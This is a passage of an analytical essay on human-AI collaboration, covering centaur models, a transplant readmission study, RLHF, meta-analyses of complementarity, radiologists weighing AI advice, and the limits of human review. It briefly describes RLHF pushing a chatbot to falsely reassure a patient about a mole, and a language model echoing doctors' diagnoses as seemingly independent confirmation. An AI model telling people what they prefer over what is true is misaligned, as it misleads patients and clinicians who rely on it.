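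A better test would pit teams against the same engine playing alone, with equal hardware and time. Even then, small contributions would be hard to detect. If a person gave the team a 1% chance of winning each game and all other games were draws, a series of 16 games would contain no wins about 85% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one win would require about 300 games. The clinic would have a similar problem if it tested its dermatologist only on lesions that the model always gets right.

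The unfinished games may also differ from the finished ones. In his world final, Edwards spent 37 moves provoking one pawn advance from Sergey Osipov. He thought he could force the next advance too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He changed his plan and drew after 119 moves. Edwards suspects that slow manoeuvring like this is now the main way a person can contribute. If he is right, any wins may come late.

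Earlier in his career, Edwards found clearer opportunities to improve on the engines' choices. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a dead draw. Edwards found a different rook move, whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines to detect, and won. He thinks such chances largely disappeared when engines began using neural networks.

### Merging the judgement into the model

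Saghafian and Idan instead use "centaur" for a model that learns from a person's subjective judgements, such as preferences, opinions and decisions. They compare human-in-the-loop methods to a partnership between two businesses and centaurs to a merger. In their view, most human-in-the-loop methods treat the person as a "service provider" who supplies true labels or prepares a training set. A clinic that divides its workload also uses the dermatologist's judgement, but on different cases from the model's. In what they call meta-learning, experts judge a model's outputs or help tune its settings, but the training itself doesn't use their opinions.

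They call the centaur's way of learning *symbiotic learning*, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. The model learns from more than one dataset, and at least one of them records human judgement.
2. That judgement directly affects the final model's parameters.
3. The designers limit its influence, to suit the task, the person's expertise and the quality of the feedback.

Saghafian and Idan express this as an optimisation in three steps:

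θ̂_M = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ_data(z; θ) over the outcome data

θ̂_H = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ_human(z; θ) over the human judgements

γ̂ = the γ that minimises the average of ℓ_comb(z; γ, θ̂_M, θ̂_H), subject to C(γ, θ̂_M) ≤ c₁ and C(γ, θ̂_H) ≤ c₂

Here z is one example and each ℓ is a penalty for errors. The first step trains an ordinary model on what happened, and the second trains a model of what people think. The third finds the parameters γ of the combined model. C measures how close the combined model is to each of the first two models, or how far it is from them, and c₁ and c₂ are the limits on C. Some versions leave out one or both of the first two steps.

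The simplest version has a single penalty:

ℓ₁(y, h(x)) + λ · ℓ₂(yʰ, h(x))

The model's answer h(x) should be close to both the true outcome y and the person's judgement yʰ, and λ sets the weight given to that judgement. Suppose a small batch of biopsies suggests a cut-off of 0.43, although the correct one is 0.37, and the dermatologist, who is cautious, refers everything above 0.30. If the penalties are squared distances from these two cut-offs and λ is 0.4, the best compromise is about 0.39. The clinic would then misroute about 230 patients a year, compared with 600 if it used only the biopsies and 700 if it used only her judgement. Combining two flawed sources can therefore work better than using either alone when their errors are in opposite directions. But if the biopsies had correctly suggested 0.37, the same λ would have lowered the cut-off to 0.35 and sent 200 patients a year to hospital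 unnecessarily.

Centaur models differ less from human-in-the-loop methods than the merger comparison suggests. If human-in-the-loop means any planned human input to training or decisions, a centaur model is one kind of it. A dermatologist who clicks "refer" on an ambiguous lesion does the same thing whether the designers treat her answer as a true label or as an opinion. Saghafian and Idan also describe the learning as mutual, with the person as an equal partner, but in the equations only the models learn.

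### The transplant study

The main test of a centaur model comes from Dean, Orfanoudaki and colleagues, in *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, who tried to predict which transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They had records of 1,537 patients who had received a kidney, liver or heart at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona, of whom 23% returned. They built the centaur in four steps:

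1. They trained an algorithm called XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, on patients' records and outcomes.
2. They asked 38 clinicians to estimate the risk for up to five patients each, using the same information as the algorithm. This gave them 125 assessments of 83 patients.
3. They fitted a formula to those assessments, so that they could estimate what a typical clinician would think of any patient.
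4. They added the formula's result to each patient's record as an extra column and retrained XGBoost.

The best-fitting formula was a weighted sum of six variables:

risk = −0.5012 + 0.0023 · age + 0.0081 · body mass index + 0.0033 · creatinine + 0.0015 · average glucose + 0.0246 · HbA1c + 0.0161 if the patient has a history of diabetes

Creatinine is a measure of kidney function and HbA1c reflects blood sugar over several months. For a 56-year-old with a body mass index of 27.8, creatinine of 2.2, average glucose of 143, HbA1c of 5.7 and no diabetes, the formula gives a risk of about 21%. A history of diabetes would raise it to 23%.

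Dean and colleagues compared the models using the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned to hospital has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Suppose two patients who returned had predicted risks of 0.6 and 0.3, and three who didn't had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient who returned has the higher predicted risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% on average. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so a clinician who overestimated every patient's risk by the same amount would have the same AUC.

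| | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for the clinicians' judgement | 57.11% | 75.58% |
| Algorithm alone | 84.00% | 86.75% |
| Centaur model | 86.42% | 88.05% |

The clinicians' formula was slightly less accurate than predicting that nobody will return, which would be right for about 77% of patients. Adding the formula to the algorithm still raised the AUC by 2.42 points. In a second comparison, the AUC rose from 81.61% to 83.61%.

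These gains are small for a test of this size. Dean and colleagues set aside a quarter of the patients for testing and left out those in the survey, which leaves about 300 people. The gain in accuracy is therefore about four more correct predictions. By a standard formula, an AUC of 84% on that many patients has a margin of error of about six points either way. Comparing two models on the same patients is more precise, but chance could still account for much of the difference.

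The study also tested a centaur team. After giving their first estimate, the clinicians saw the algorithm's prediction and could revise their estimate. On average, they moved 36% of the way towards the prediction. For example, a clinician who started at 20% and saw a prediction of 50% would end at about 31%. The AUC of their estimates rose from 55.03% to 61.24%.

The results behind that average differed greatly by specialty. The transplant specialists improved from 64.82% to 87.68%, which was better than the algorithm's 73.93% on the patients they assessed. The endocrinologists improved only from 50.87% to 52.22%, although the algorithm scored 93.73% on their patients. The transplant specialists made only 47 assessments, so their result is weak evidence that they and the algorithm complement each other. The endocrinologists' result suggests that they ignored very good advice.

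### Where the improvement could come from

Dean and colleagues prove that their centaur does at least as well as any weighted average of the algorithm's prediction and the clinicians'. The proof is simple. Let f(x) be the algorithm's prediction for patient x and l(x) the clinicians'. A weighted average is:

v(x) = α · f(x) + (1 − α) · l(x)

In the proof, f is a weighted sum of terms. The centaur combines the same terms, which can have new weights, with l(x), which can have any weight. Multiplying f's weights by α and giving l(x) a weight of 1 − α produces a weighted average of f and l(x). Every such average is therefore a possible centaur, so the centaur's best fit can't be worse than the best of them.

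This would also be true if l(x) were the patient's hospital room number, because the theorem compares a larger set of possible models with a smaller one, and the larger set always contains a fit at least as good. The theorem doesn't guarantee better predictions for new patients when the model learns from a limited sample, and an extra column can then make them worse.

Their second theorem is more informative because it compares the centaur with the algorithm alone. The gain depends partly on how much of the clinicians' judgement a model of the same form as the algorithm could not reproduce. If the algorithm were a weighted sum of the patient's variables, adding the clinicians' formula would change nothing, because that formula is also a weighted sum of those variables.

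There is some room to improve on XGBoost because it isn't a weighted sum of the variables. A decision tree splits on one variable at a time, so it can only approximate a sum in steps. Suppose the clinic should refer a lesion when its score and a measure of how irregular its border is add up to more than 1, and both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree that divides the scores into four ranges, with one border threshold for each, gets about 6% of lesions wrong. Getting that down to 1% would take 25 ranges, and enough labelled lesions to set a threshold for each. If somebody adds the sum as an extra column, the tree needs only one split. XGBoost combines many trees, which reduces the problem, but it still has to learn the steps from data.

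The clinicians' formula may have helped in this way, by suggesting which variables to add together and in roughly what proportions. The clinicians would have learned this from earlier patients. But the formula gives the model no new information about the current patient, because every number in it is already in the record.

The gain may also have had little to do with the clinicians' judgement. Another weighted sum of the same six variables might have worked as well, or the second round of training might have produced a better result than the first by chance. To check, researchers could repeat the last step with random weights in the formula, and again with weights fitted to the outcomes. If the AUC rose just as much, the clinicians' judgement would not explain the gain.

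Dean and colleagues argue that a centaur benefits most when people have knowledge that the data don't contain, such as tacit knowledge from long experience, but they acknowledge that their case study doesn't capture it. A formula fitted to a small survey will tend to miss such knowledge even when the experts have it. If the clinic's dermatologist assessed 125 lesions, only about six would be pale melanomas. She might recognise all six, but a formula that rises steadily with the score would still predict that she considers low-scoring lesions safe.

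### A real opinion or a predicted one

A different kind of centaur model could use what the dermatologist notices about each patient. She would examine every lesion, and her opinion would go into the model along with the score. Her opinion could then reflect information missing from the photograph, such as that a lesion was hard to the touch or that it was growing. Saghafian and Idan describe this design but consider it impractical in most cases, because somebody has to give an opinion on every case, both in training and in use. At the clinic, that would mean 10,000 opinions a year.

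Predicting the opinion removes both that work and the person. Dean and colleagues present this as an advantage, since their method doesn't need "continuous human supervision". After the survey, the model can assess every future patient without further input from the 38 clinicians. Clinicians could still read its predictions and make the decision, but they would then be a centaur team using a centaur model.

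The difference matters most when conditions change. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera that makes every lesion look darker and raises each lesion's score by 0.05. A centaur model would needlessly refer about 500 patients a year, because it learned the dermatologist's judgement from the old photographs. A dermatologist looking at the patients would probably notice that many of these lesions were harmless. Old survey answers also wouldn't meet a legal requirement for human oversight, which would need a person who can step in.

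### Learning from human preferences

Saghafian and Idan's largest claim is that language models "have quietly moved to become centaurs". They mainly have in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. For a question x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, a typical penalty is:

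−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here r is the reward model's score. The penalty shrinks as the preferred answer moves further ahead. The language model then trains to maximise:

average reward − β · (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The penalty is meant to stop the model from fitting the raters' preferences too closely. Saghafian and Idan give GPT-4 as an example of a model trained this way.

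Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a mole that needs checking. Before training, the model is equally likely to recommend a check or to wrongly tell the patient that the mole is harmless. If 60% of raters prefer the reassuring answer, the best-fitting reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. With β = 1, the trained model gives the reassuring answer 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, it does so about 98% of the time.

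RLHF meets the three conditions for symbiotic learning, at least formally. It uses both text and human judgements, the judgements change the model's parameters, and a penalty, weighted by β, limits their influence. But the third condition requires the limit to suit the raters' expertise, and the same β normally applies whatever they are judging, so a large β limits the influence of good judgements as much as bad ones.

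Saghafian and Idan's definition is harder to apply to reasoning models. They say that a model trained only on people's written chains of reasoning is not a full centaur, because such reasoning is conscious, whereas intuition is unconscious pattern recognition. But a rater who looks up a fact before choosing between two answers is also reasoning consciously, and the recorded choice looks the same as one made on instinct. By this test, two identical sets of ratings could produce a centaur in one case and not in the other. Saghafian and Idan support the importance of intuition with findings that OpenAI's o1 did no better than GPT-4 on ambiguous tasks, but those findings are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

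They also credit these methods with much of language models' success. They cite a study in which GPT-4 made far fewer errors than older GPT models on a test of reflective thinking, and report that the researchers considered heavier use of RLHF the most plausible reason. That may be right, but successive models also differ in size, training data and many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

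Saghafian and Idan accept that centaurs are not always better. They distinguish how well a model performs a task from how well it matches human preferences or behaviour. The two measures are the same when the goal is to please users or imitate people. For example, CENTaUR, a 2023 model by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, learned from records of people's choices to predict such choices. The two measures can differ when the goal is to be correct, because a model that learns from people can also learn their biases.

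RLHF is a human-in-the-loop design that resembles active learning, because people answer questions during training and the model's answer is final once it is in use. But the raters say which answer is better, and needn't know the right one. They can penalise faults that are easier to recognise than to define, such as rudeness or a failure to answer the question. In some versions they also compare answers from the partly trained model, so they can correct faults that the training has created. They can't reliably correct a false answer that sounds right to them, and their approval makes the model more likely to repeat it.

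## Whether a person and a model together beat the better of the two

A dermatologist who consults a model may do better than she would alone but worse than the model would alone. *Complementarity* means that a person and a model together do better than either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call this "synergy", and they use "augmentation" for cases where the pair beats only the person alone.

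Suppose the dermatologist gets 80% of referrals right alone and 86% right with the model, while the model alone gets 90% right. With 10,000 referrals a year, the model helps her make 600 more correct decisions. But the clinic would make another 400 correct decisions if she always followed the model.

Augmentation is a sensible goal where the law or concern for safety requires a person to decide, because the clinic can't then use the model alone. If the clinic is free to choose and cares only about accuracy, it needs complementarity to justify using both the person and the model.

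### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose again that the model is right on 90% of lesions and the dermatologist on 80%, and that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Their answers then combine like this:

| | Dermatologist right | Dermatologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72% | 18% |
| Model wrong | 8% | 2% |

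There are only two possible answers, "refer" and "do not refer", so the person and the model disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. That happens on 18% + 8% = 26% of lesions. If she always picked the right side in a disagreement, the pair would get 98% right, because both are wrong on the other 2%. If she settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, the pair would get 72% + 13% = 85% right, which is worse than the model alone.

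To beat the model, she has to side with the right answer in a share q of disagreements such that:

72% + 26% · q > 90%

q must therefore be more than 18/26, or about 69%. She would reach that figure by always siding with the model, so her own judgement has to do better than always agreeing would.

She is right in only 31% of disagreements, but overruling the model helps only when she is more likely than not to be right. She therefore has to recognise the lesions on which she is much more reliable than usual. Suppose she is right on 95% of one half of the lesions and 65% of the other. If she can tell the halves apart, and trusts herself on the first and the model on the second, the pair gets 92.5% right. If she feels equally sure about every lesion and always trusts herself, the pair gets 80% right.

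Shared mistakes make complementarity harder to achieve. If she and the model are both wrong on 6% of lesions instead of 2%, with the same overall accuracies, they disagree on only 18%. Picking the right answer in every disagreement would then give 94% accuracy, and she would have to pick it in more than 78% of them to beat the model.

### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some tested several conditions, so there are 370 results, or effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues express each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary, with a correction for small samples.

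On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). In the second comparison, the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the studies in the analysis used the same interface for several tasks. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If people's errors on the hotel reviews were independent of the AI's, people chose the right answer in about 60% of their disagreements with the AI, and they needed to do so in 69% to match its accuracy.

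The type of task also made a statistically significant difference. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), although with only 34 effect sizes this gain could be due to chance. This difference may be because a person can supply the idea for a text and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks both did the whole task and the person then made the final choice.

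Comparing the pair with "the better of the two" is slightly biased against the pair. Suppose a person, a model and the pair are all really 80% accurate, and each measurement has a standard error of two percentage points. The higher of the two separate scores will average about 81%, so the pair will appear about a point worse on average. This bias can matter when the person and the model are closely matched, but it is unlikely to explain large losses where the model was far ahead.

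Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with generative AI, and had AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the results. The two analyses share almost no studies but found much the same pattern:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
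| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The last figure for 2026 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20, which is still a loss. A second AI agent, from a different company's model family, checked 30 papers and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The human checks were also small, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent ones.

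The 2026 analysis also found better results, by both measures, where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, too few to tell whether dividing the work helped. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 analysis but made no significant difference in the 2024 one. Such comparisons are weak evidence about causes, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many other ways.

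The same seems to be true in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with a model did not consistently do better than the model alone.

### Radiologists who underweight advice and count it twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied what goes wrong when experts receive good advice. They had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, both, or neither. The researchers judged the diagnoses against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

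The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make their diagnoses more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and made them worse when it was unsure. The losses are odd, because a person who weighs evidence correctly should never do worse on average with more of it.

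To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to the radiologists' estimates:

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only what the AI added to her own reading of the X-ray. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

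With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should quadruple the odds multiplies them by only about 1.4, since 4^0.26 ≈ 1.4. Such underweighting wastes good advice, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that it cannot by itself make a person's decisions worse than they would be without the advice, if she weighs her own evidence correctly.

Treating the AI's view as independent can lead a person to a worse decision than they would have made alone. Suppose the clinic's dermatologist is suspicious of a mole because of a dark scab, and the software gives it a high score because of the same scab. The score adds no new information, so her odds should not change. If she takes it as a second opinion, she counts the scab twice. Even if she gives the score a weight of only 0.26, she may then refer a harmless mole that she would have cleared alone. Similarly, when the AI put the probability of a disease between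 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct weighting would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This recommendation is close to the deferral rules for dividing a workload, but adds that the expert should usually not see the model's answer.

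The average also hides differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment using all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions, and counted each diagnosis as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more, as did those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy. The link with confidence fits the arithmetic of disagreement, because a person has to know when she is likely to be right. However, it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a different measure of how well confidence matched accuracy.

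These radiologists had little time to get used to the AI, and they might learn to weigh its output better with daily use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, in real clinical work. Agreement between radiologists and the AI changed over time and continued to vary from one radiologist to another, which the paper interprets as active judgement rather than passive acceptance. But radiologists can judge actively and still overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

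### Doctors working with a language model

Language models can both give a probability and discuss the case, which might make their advice easier to weigh. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a discouraging early result from a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

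One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model well. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a version of GPT-4 built to organise the collaboration for them. The model gave its own diagnoses, listed where they agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, criticised both, and invited discussion. The trial had 70 doctors and used the same cases as the earlier one. Some doctors saw the model's opinion first, while others wrote down their own answers before seeing it.

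Doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Without the model, doctors averaged 75%. The paper reports a score of 87% for the model alone in one place and 90% in another, not significantly different from the scores of the doctors who used it. This is good evidence of augmentation but no sign of complementarity.

The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the model's opinion second, according to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Their rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at a case again. This doesn't affect the comparison with the other group.

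For doctors who saw the model's opinion second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In those 12, the doctor gave up a better answer after talking to the model. An average score would not show these declines, and a doctor in such a case may feel that she has just corrected a mistake.

The doctors' answers influenced the model too. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both in the same message. In a sample of cases where the model had seen the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In cases where it hadn't seen any, its list fully matched a doctor's first three diagnoses only 3% of the time. A doctor whose first guess is wrong may therefore receive what looks like independent confirmation. The clinic could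 avoid this by sending the model the case alone and adding the doctor's answers after it replies.

The way a model presents its advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than doctors with no advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Either difference could be due to chance, but the paper reports that the format of the advice had a large effect.

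### Pooling the answers by a rule

The dermatologist and the model can each answer separately, and a formula can combine their answers, so she doesn't have to settle the disagreement herself. The formula also needs a measure of how sure each of them is, because the answers alone add little. If the model is always 90% reliable and the dermatologist always 80%, with independent errors, the best formula follows the model every time.

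Suppose half of all lesions of a certain kind need referral. For one of them, the model gives a 30% chance that referral is needed, or odds of 3 to 7, and the dermatologist gives 95%, or 19 to 1. If their evidence is independent and their probabilities are accurate, the formula multiplies the odds to get 57 to 7, or about 89%, so the patient is referred. If the dermatologist had said only 60%, or 3 to 2, the combined odds would be 9 to 14, or about 39%, and the patient would go home.

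When the evidence overlaps, multiplying the odds counts the scab twice, a mistake she might also have made herself. But a formula fitted to past cases can give each opinion an appropriate weight. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one using the AI's predictions and estimates that radiologists had made with the clinical history but without the AI. The combination had an AUC (the ranking measure from the transplant study) of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone.

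This is some of the best evidence for complementarity, and it comes from the same experiment in which the AI's advice failed to improve diagnoses. The radiologists had information that the AI lacked, but they could not combine it well with the AI's advice themselves.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) tests whether radiologists' answers contain information that is missing from the predictions of eight top X-ray models from a public competition. The models were competitive with the radiologists overall, but the method can identify groups of X-rays where a radiologist's answer is still likely to help. A clinic could then ask for a second opinion only on those X-rays. In the German breast-screening simulation, the combination outperformed both the radiologist and the model, but it divided the mammograms between them instead of pooling their answers.

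Pooling also has drawbacks. The 0.88 was calculated after the experiment, not measured in a working system. If radiologists knew that a formula would reduce the influence of their estimates, they might start to exaggerate them, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave for later research. Pooling also requires the dermatologist to give an opinion on every case the formula covers. And because the formula makes the final choice, the arrangement is no longer a centaur team.

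The formula also depends on what people see before they answer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people did better if they knew a model had passed them a case but did not see its prediction. In another, changing the confidence a model displayed changed people's judgements. Weights learned from a dermatologist's unaided opinions could therefore be wrong once she sees the model's score first. Gao and colleagues propose deciding jointly, for each case, whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine the answers.

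### As models get better

Better models make complementarity harder to achieve. The next table keeps the dermatologist at 80%, with independent errors, and changes only the model:

| Model's accuracy | Cases where they disagree | Accuracy with perfect choices | Share of disagreements she must get right to match the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 96% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 98% | 69% |
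| 95% | 23% | 99% | 83% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 99.8% | 96% |

With a 99% accurate model, she would disagree with it on 2,060 of the 10,000 patients and be right on 80 of them. Overruling the model on only those 80 would improve the results, but if she also overruled it on 81 of the others, the pair would do worse than the model alone.

Both meta-analyses found that people gained more from AI when it outperformed them. As models improve, experiments that compare people with and without AI may therefore report larger benefits, even where the AI alone would have been more accurate. The doctors' trial used GPT-4, which is now very old. A stronger model might have raised the doctors' scores further and still outscored them by a wider margin.

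The maze study by Li and colleagues suggests that a person remains useful to a capable model when the person starts closer to the target. The two strongest models, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B, reached the target in every game they played with a person, wherever the person started. With Command R, the weakest model, the team succeeded in 17.5% of games when the model's character started closer to the target and in 45% when the person's did. For a model that always succeeds, the person's contribution can be measured by the number of moves instead of the success rate. When the person started closer, the model's character needed at least seven moves to reach the target, while the person's needed only five. Only the model could see the whole maze, so the fastest solution was for the model to direct the person to the target.

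The study didn't test people alone, so it doesn't show whether the pairs beat the better of the two. But the person's advantage came from having information the model lacked, so better reasoning by the model would not have removed it. A dermatologist who looks at the same photograph as the model has no such advantage and will have less to add as the model improves. If she can also touch the lesion or ask how fast it has grown, she has information the model lacks, however well it reads photographs.

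That advantage can disappear too. The AI in the radiology experiment had no access to clinical histories, mainly because privacy rules and the work of preparing the records make them hard to obtain for training. If a nurse at the clinic began to record how hard each lesion felt and how fast it was growing, the model could learn from those notes.

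## What each arrangement allows a human overseer to catch

Companies and governments often present a person in the loop as a safety measure. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US rules for AI in government, and doubts that it keeps anyone accountable. The case for it has four premises:

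1. The person sees the cases that the system gets wrong.
2. She can tell that they are wrong.
3. She has the time and the authority to stop them.
4. She answers for the result.

The first three multiply. Suppose the clinic's dermatologist sees half of the classifier's mistakes, recognises 60% of the ones she sees, and has time to reverse 80% of the ones she recognises. She stops 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% of them. If training taught her to recognise every mistake she saw, the figure would rise only to 40%, because she would still not see half of the mistakes.

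Making the overseer answer for the result gives her a reason to look carefully and gives a harmed patient someone to complain to. But it doesn't stop mistakes by itself, and she may have to answer for mistakes she had no chance of stopping.

### Who is in a position to stop a mistake

A dermatologist who labels photographs for active learning influences thousands of later decisions but can't stop any of them, because her work is over before the patients arrive. With deferral, she has full authority only over the lesions that reach her, so she can't catch errors such as the 44 the model made in the earlier example with 80% coverage.

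The table also covers what Punzi and colleagues call "human overseeing". It has separate rows for Baum and Laux's "gate", a person who must approve each decision, and their "switch", a person who can step in to stop one.

| Arrangement | Does she see the wrong cases? | Can she tell they are wrong? | Can she stop them? | Does she answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | Some, mostly near the cut-off | Often not, as these are the hardest cases | No, she affects only later decisions | Rarely |
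| Interactive machine learning | Those she thinks of looking for | Usually, if she knows the subject | Only before the model enters service | Partly, if she decides when it is ready |
| Machine teaching | None, unless she tests the model | Yes, if her own rule is right | Only before the model enters service | Partly, for what she taught |
| Deferral | Only among the cases that the rule sends her | If she is good at those cases | Yes for those cases, no for the rest | For the cases she decides |
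| Centaur team | All | If her mistakes differ from the model's | Yes | Yes |
| Centaur model | None, as no person is present | No | No | No, the clinic does |
| Reviewer as gate | All | Less often when mistakes are rare | Yes, if she has time to look | Yes, even for cases she barely saw |
| Supervisor as switch | Those she happens to check | If she looks closely | Only if she acts in time | Often, even for cases she never saw |

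The centaur team and the gate are the best arrangements for catching errors, but both depend heavily on whether the overseer can tell a wrong answer from a right one. The evidence is most discouraging about that ability.

An overseer can watch totals as well as individual cases. Punzi and colleagues list things to track, such as changes in the incoming data and the model's performance on particular groups of cases. Suppose again that a new camera adds 0.05 to every score, so that the clinic's referral rate rises from 63% to 68%. In an average week of 192 patients, that means about ten extra referrals, which could easily be chance. Over a month, there would be about 42 extra referrals among 833 patients, three times the typical random variation, and somebody who watches the rate should notice. By then, about 42 people would have made a needless trip. This method also detects only changes,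 so it would miss the pale melanomas, which the classifier has got wrong from the start.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose the classifier makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer checks every decision. She catches 60% of the errors, which is 12, and leaves 8. She also overturns 3% of the 980 correct decisions, which is about 29. The clinic ends up with about 37 errors, nearly twice the 20 it would have had without her.

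Her record might still look impressive, because she has overruled the classifier about 41 times. A manager who counted every override as a caught mistake would credit her with catching twice as many mistakes as the classifier made.

If p is the classifier's error rate, s the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of correct decisions that she overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when:

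p · s > (1 − p) · f

With s = 60% and f = 3%, review helps only if the classifier's error rate is above 4.8%. At an error rate of 2%, she could catch every mistake and still leave the clinic with 29 errors from overturning correct decisions. If she catches 60% of mistakes at that error rate, she would have to overturn fewer than 1.2% of correct decisions for review to help.

It also matters which decisions she reviews. Suppose all 20 errors are missed referrals, so the classifier correctly refers 610 patients and sends 390 home. If she checks everybody, she finds 12 of the missed referrals but cancels about 18 that patients needed, so missed referrals rise from 20 to about 26. If she checks only the 390 patients due to be sent home, she still finds the 12, and needlessly refers about 11 other people. That leaves about 19 errors, close to the classifier's original 20, but only 8 are missed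 referrals, and she reviews 61% fewer cases.

The second design is clearly better for a clinic that worries mostly about missed cancers, though both could be advertised as "every rejection checked by a dermatologist".

### Accepting the machine's answer

The calculation assumed that the reviewer judges each case on its merits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the share of errors she catches. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled studies of medical decision aids and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

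*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right.

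Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias occurs even when people have a single task, if checking the machine's answer is mentally demanding. Early research on the bias mostly involved people doing several things at once, such as flying an aircraft while monitoring instruments, but removing such distractions would not be enough to protect the dermatologist.

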